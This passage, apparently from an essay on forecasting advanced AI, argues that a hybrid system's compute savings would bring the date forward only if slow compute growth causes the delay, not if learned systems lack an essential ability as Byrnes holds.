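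How a hybrid could help depends on why a forecaster expects a late date. If they expect effective compute to grow slowly, a compute saving brings the date forward by many years, and designers have plenty of time to achieve it. If they instead think, as Byrnes does, that learned systems lack some essential ability, training those systems with a hundredth of the compute will not bring the date forward. A hybrid would then help only by supplying the missing ability, and the formula for converting compute into years can't be used to estimate when that will happen.
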